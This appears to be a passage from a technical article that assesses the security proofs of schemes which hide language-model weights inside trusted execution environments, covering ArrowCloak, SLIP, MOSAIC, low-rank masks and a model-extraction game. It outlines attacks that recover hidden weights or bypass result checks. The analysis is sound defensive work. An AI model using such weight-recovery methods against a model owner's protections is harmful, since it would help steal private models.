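The scaling doesn't match. Multiplying each number in the equation 2 = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 by 16 turns the left side into 32 but the right side into 8 × 48 + 8 = 392, because the product gains two factors of 16 and the other terms gain only one. Taking remainders doesn't fix this. A fix would require rescaling the product and accounting for the rounding errors, and the paper does neither.

ArrowCloak's distributions differ from those in standard LWE, where A is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it. In ArrowCloak, the obfuscated weights and the fine-tuning changes both depend on the private weights, and the secret has the structure of a scaling, a shared mask and a shuffle.

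The designers checked only the errors, which are the changes introduced by fine-tuning. These looked roughly bell-shaped, and a statistical test found no significant evidence against a normal distribution. Neither check can show that the errors are independent of the obfuscated weights.

They also checked that the errors' standard deviation exceeded 2√768 ≈ 55. That standard deviation depends on the scaling factor. Multiplying a typical fine-tuning change of 0.001 by 2¹⁶ gives about 66, but the multiplication does not hide the weights. In LWE, the size of the errors matters relative to the modulus.

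According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Chiang and colleagues had separately criticised the argument in July 2026, in the paper that introduced their scheme, MOSAIC. They observed that if the fine-tuning changes are replaced with fresh random errors, an attacker can tell the results apart from the real ones.

These gaps remove the reason to think that ArrowCloak is hard to break, but they don't show how to break it. ArrowRevelio later gave an efficient attack.

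### A proof that does hold

The one-time pad, which many TEE schemes use to hide a layer's inputs, has a complete security proof if the arithmetic uses a finite field. One such field is the whole numbers from 0 to 10, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 11. To hide the number 7, the TEE picks a random number from 0 to 10, also 7 in this example, adds it to get 14, and sends the remainder, 3.

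The attacker learns nothing about the hidden number from the 3, because each possible number has exactly one pad that gives 3. If the number were 2, for example, the pad would be 1. All the pads are equally likely, so a simulator can imitate the message perfectly by picking a random number from 0 to 10. The proof holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

This proof doesn't work for ordinary decimal numbers, because no distribution makes all of them equally likely. If the TEE adds a random number between −100 and 100 and sends 105, the attacker knows that the hidden number is at least 5. The proof also requires a fresh pad for each message, so it doesn't cover the shortcut of mixing a few stored noise vectors, which *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes as a reuse of secret keys.

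### What SLIP proves

*SLIP* (2024) describes a scheme that splits each weight matrix into a secret part, which stays on a trusted device, and an exposed part, which goes to an untrusted one. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) gives the definitions and proofs for the scheme. It separates the question of whether the messages leak the secret part from the question of whether the exposed part is already enough to steal the model.

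The proof answers the first question. As in many TEE schemes, a one-time pad hides each layer's input. A simulator given the model's input, its output and the exposed weights can replace all the messages with random numbers, so the messages reveal nothing beyond these to a device that follows the protocol.

Jain and colleagues also give a bound for an untrusted device that returns false results. If the trusted device makes k random checks on each of a network's L layers, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most L/pᵏ, where p is the size of the field. For 32 layers, two checks per layer and a field of about 2³¹ numbers, this is 2⁻⁵⁷. Other schemes have weaker checks. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* reports an attack that completely bypasses the checks in systems like Soter and TSQP.

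Jain and colleagues define a split as safe if the exposed part gives an attacker no real advantage over queries. For every efficient attacker with the exposed part and query access, another efficient attacker must do about as well with queries alone. They assume, but don't prove, that SLIP's split is safe.

The split uses singular value decomposition. The trusted device keeps the few strongest components of each matrix, and the untrusted device gets the rest. Jain and colleagues call this method "a principled and effective heuristic".

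The exposed part is the original matrix minus a low-rank matrix, so it has the same form as a LoRO mask. If the owner fine-tuned a public checkpoint, an attacker could replace the missing part with public values. Suppose the private matrix has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the trusted device keeps the 10. The attacker sees rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the public matrix has rows (9.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), the attacker can take the 9.9 from it and build a matrix with rows (9.9, 0) and (0, 1). This attack could work well unless fine-tuning had mostly changed the strongest components.

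The definition of safety is also flawed because it allows the second attacker any number of queries that grows polynomially with the model's size, which could mean billions. Jain and colleagues note that query attacks within that limit already exist for certain networks. A split of such a network would count as safe even if the untrusted device received all the weights. A useful definition has to give both attackers the same limit on queries.

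### The extraction game

Zhou and colleagues set such budgets in a definition for the cheap TEE schemes. It takes the form of a game:

1. The owner fine-tunes a public model and installs it on the attacker's device under some obfuscation scheme.
2. The attacker gets the public checkpoint, the architecture and a full description of the scheme, but not the keys. The attacker also gets up to B labelled examples and up to T differently disguised copies of the weights, with the inputs and results the GPU handled.
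3. The attacker can choose later queries after studying earlier ones, and may use any polynomial-time method to build a surrogate.
4. The attacker wins if the surrogate's accuracy is at most five percentage points below the victim's.

A scheme can be secure under one budget and fail under another. Collapse, for example, needs four copies to remove a low-rank mask, so a scheme that refreshes its key might withstand it at T = 1 and fail at T = 4. The game also follows Kerckhoffs's principle and covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

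The five-point threshold is less satisfactory. Suppose the victim is 93% accurate and the black-box baseline is 58%. An attacker whose surrogate is 87% accurate loses the game, even though using the disguised weights closed 29 points of the 35-point gap between the baseline and the victim. On an easy task, where the baseline is 90%, the attacker wins without looking at the weights.

The threshold also makes the game almost impossible to use in a proof. Even at T = 0, when the attacker sees no weights, a proof would have to show that no efficient training method could come within five points of the victim using B examples. Nobody knows how to prove such limits for realistic tasks. The game also doesn't specify how small the attacker's chance of winning must be. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the game defines a successful attack but doesn't show that any scheme prevents one.

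A definition that compares two attackers would avoid these problems. Both would have the same public checkpoint, labelled examples, query budget and computing time, but only one would see the disguised weights and messages. A scheme would be secure if, for every attacker who sees them, some attacker who doesn't could build a surrogate almost as accurate, say within one percentage point, except with tiny probability. A simulator would be enough to prove this, because the attacker without access could use it to generate fake weights and messages, then run the other attacker's method on them. The proof wouldn't require knowing how accurate either surrogate was.

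### What the composition theorem adds

Zhou and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, combining two disguises is no easier to break than either one alone. For example, an attacker who faces weights that were only shuffled can multiply the columns by random numbers, which produces weights that are both shuffled and scaled. Any attack on the combination therefore works against shuffling alone.

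The theorem requires a simulator that can do this for everything the attacker sees, with exactly the right probabilities and the same budgets. Related keys can make that impossible. If a second shuffle reverses the first, the GPU receives the original weights, which nobody could have produced from the shuffled weights alone.

Even when the conditions hold, the combination may be no harder to break than its parts. Zhou and colleagues require a valid building block to be correct, have low overhead and resist extraction. But they don't prove that shuffling, scaling, sparse masks or low-rank masks resist extraction, and ArrowMatch defeats shuffling and scaling in most tests.

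### Masks that look random

A proof for the weights themselves would need a mask that looks random to the attacker but that the TEE can remove with little computation. A low-rank mask alone does not look random. For example, if the private matrix has rows (3, 0) and (4, 2), and the owner adds a rank-one mask with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the GPU receives rows (4, 2) and (6, 6).

An attacker who suspects that the private rows are (3, 1) and (4, 2) can subtract them from the masked rows, which leaves (1, 1) and (2, 4). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the difference can't be a rank-one mask and the guess must be wrong. Subtracting the true matrix leaves (1, 2) and (2, 4). The second row is twice the first, so this difference can be a rank-one mask. The attacker has therefore distinguished, without the key, two matrices that differ in a single entry.

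*Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) works out what such masks can guarantee over a finite field. If the hidden matrices consist of uniformly random bits and the mask is a fresh random one of rank 10, even a server with unlimited computing power has less than a 50.05% chance of guessing any one bit correctly. The paper also proves that no other way of choosing masks of the same rank could do much better, even combined with secret invertible transformations.

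The guarantee weakens quickly if the server already knows something about the matrices. For matrices of bits, the server's possible advantage doubles with every two bits of prior knowledge, by the measure Cohen and colleagues use. At rank 10, 20 bits make the bound meaningless, and a public checkpoint reveals far more than that about a fine-tuned model.

Adding sparse errors to the low-rank mask can help. Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is a relative of LWE in which most of the errors are zero. With many secrets, its samples form the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. Cryptographers believe that this sum looks random over a finite field if the rank is high enough and there are enough errors. A simulator could then replace the masked weights with random numbers, whatever the attacker knew about the checkpoint.

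These are the same two kinds of mask as in the common form (W + S + L)DΠ, but the published schemes use ordinary decimal numbers and masks chosen mainly for speed. Making the masks large enough for a proof would give the TEE more work, as the higher-rank masks for BERT-Base did. The method suits much wider layers better.

*Encrypted Matrix-Vector Products from Secret Dual Codes* presents protocols based on variants of learning parity with noise (LPN). A client uploads an encrypted matrix once, keeps a short key, and then sends encrypted inputs. The server helps compute the products but learns nothing about the matrix or the inputs.

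MOSAIC applies similar ideas to language models. According to *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), it hides both the user's input and the model. It adds random noise to the computation, which leaves a small chance of error, and doesn't check the GPUs' results. Its security is based on LWE and LPN, problems that cryptographers have studied for years, whereas SLIP assumes that its split is safe.

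It is also designed for data centres, where a trusted GPU passes work to faster untrusted ones. In a test with a 72-billion-parameter model and three untrusted H200 GPUs, the trusted side took 43 milliseconds per generated token. A phone's TEE has no comparable hardware.

A precise claim also makes mistakes easier to find. Merbaum and colleagues examined one version of an earlier scheme, Slalom at the Carnival, which reuses public structure to make its masks. They showed that it can leak information about the user's input, contrary to its stated guarantee.

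### When a proof is too slow

The provable methods are far too slow for a self-contained program. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that obfuscating a single logical AND of 32 bits takes 23.5 minutes and produces an 11.6 GB program that needs 77 seconds to run. ArrowCloak, by comparison, ran language and image models 2.83 times as fast, on average, as a TEE alone.

An owner who can't wait for a practical proof may reasonably choose a heuristic. It can stop people who would copy an unprotected file but wouldn't do the research needed to break the protection, and a model that the owner replaces every few months may only need protection for that long. But an attack becomes much easier to carry out once somebody has published it. ArrowRevelio, for example, took expert work to design but runs in seconds.

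People can come to trust a scheme that has no security proof. AES, the standard cipher for most internet traffic, has no proof that it is hard to break. People rely on it because its designers published every detail, cryptographers agreed on what would count as a break, and decades of attempts have failed to produce a practical one. Weight obfuscation designers could do the same by publishing their schemes with fixed budgets and inviting attacks tailored to them.
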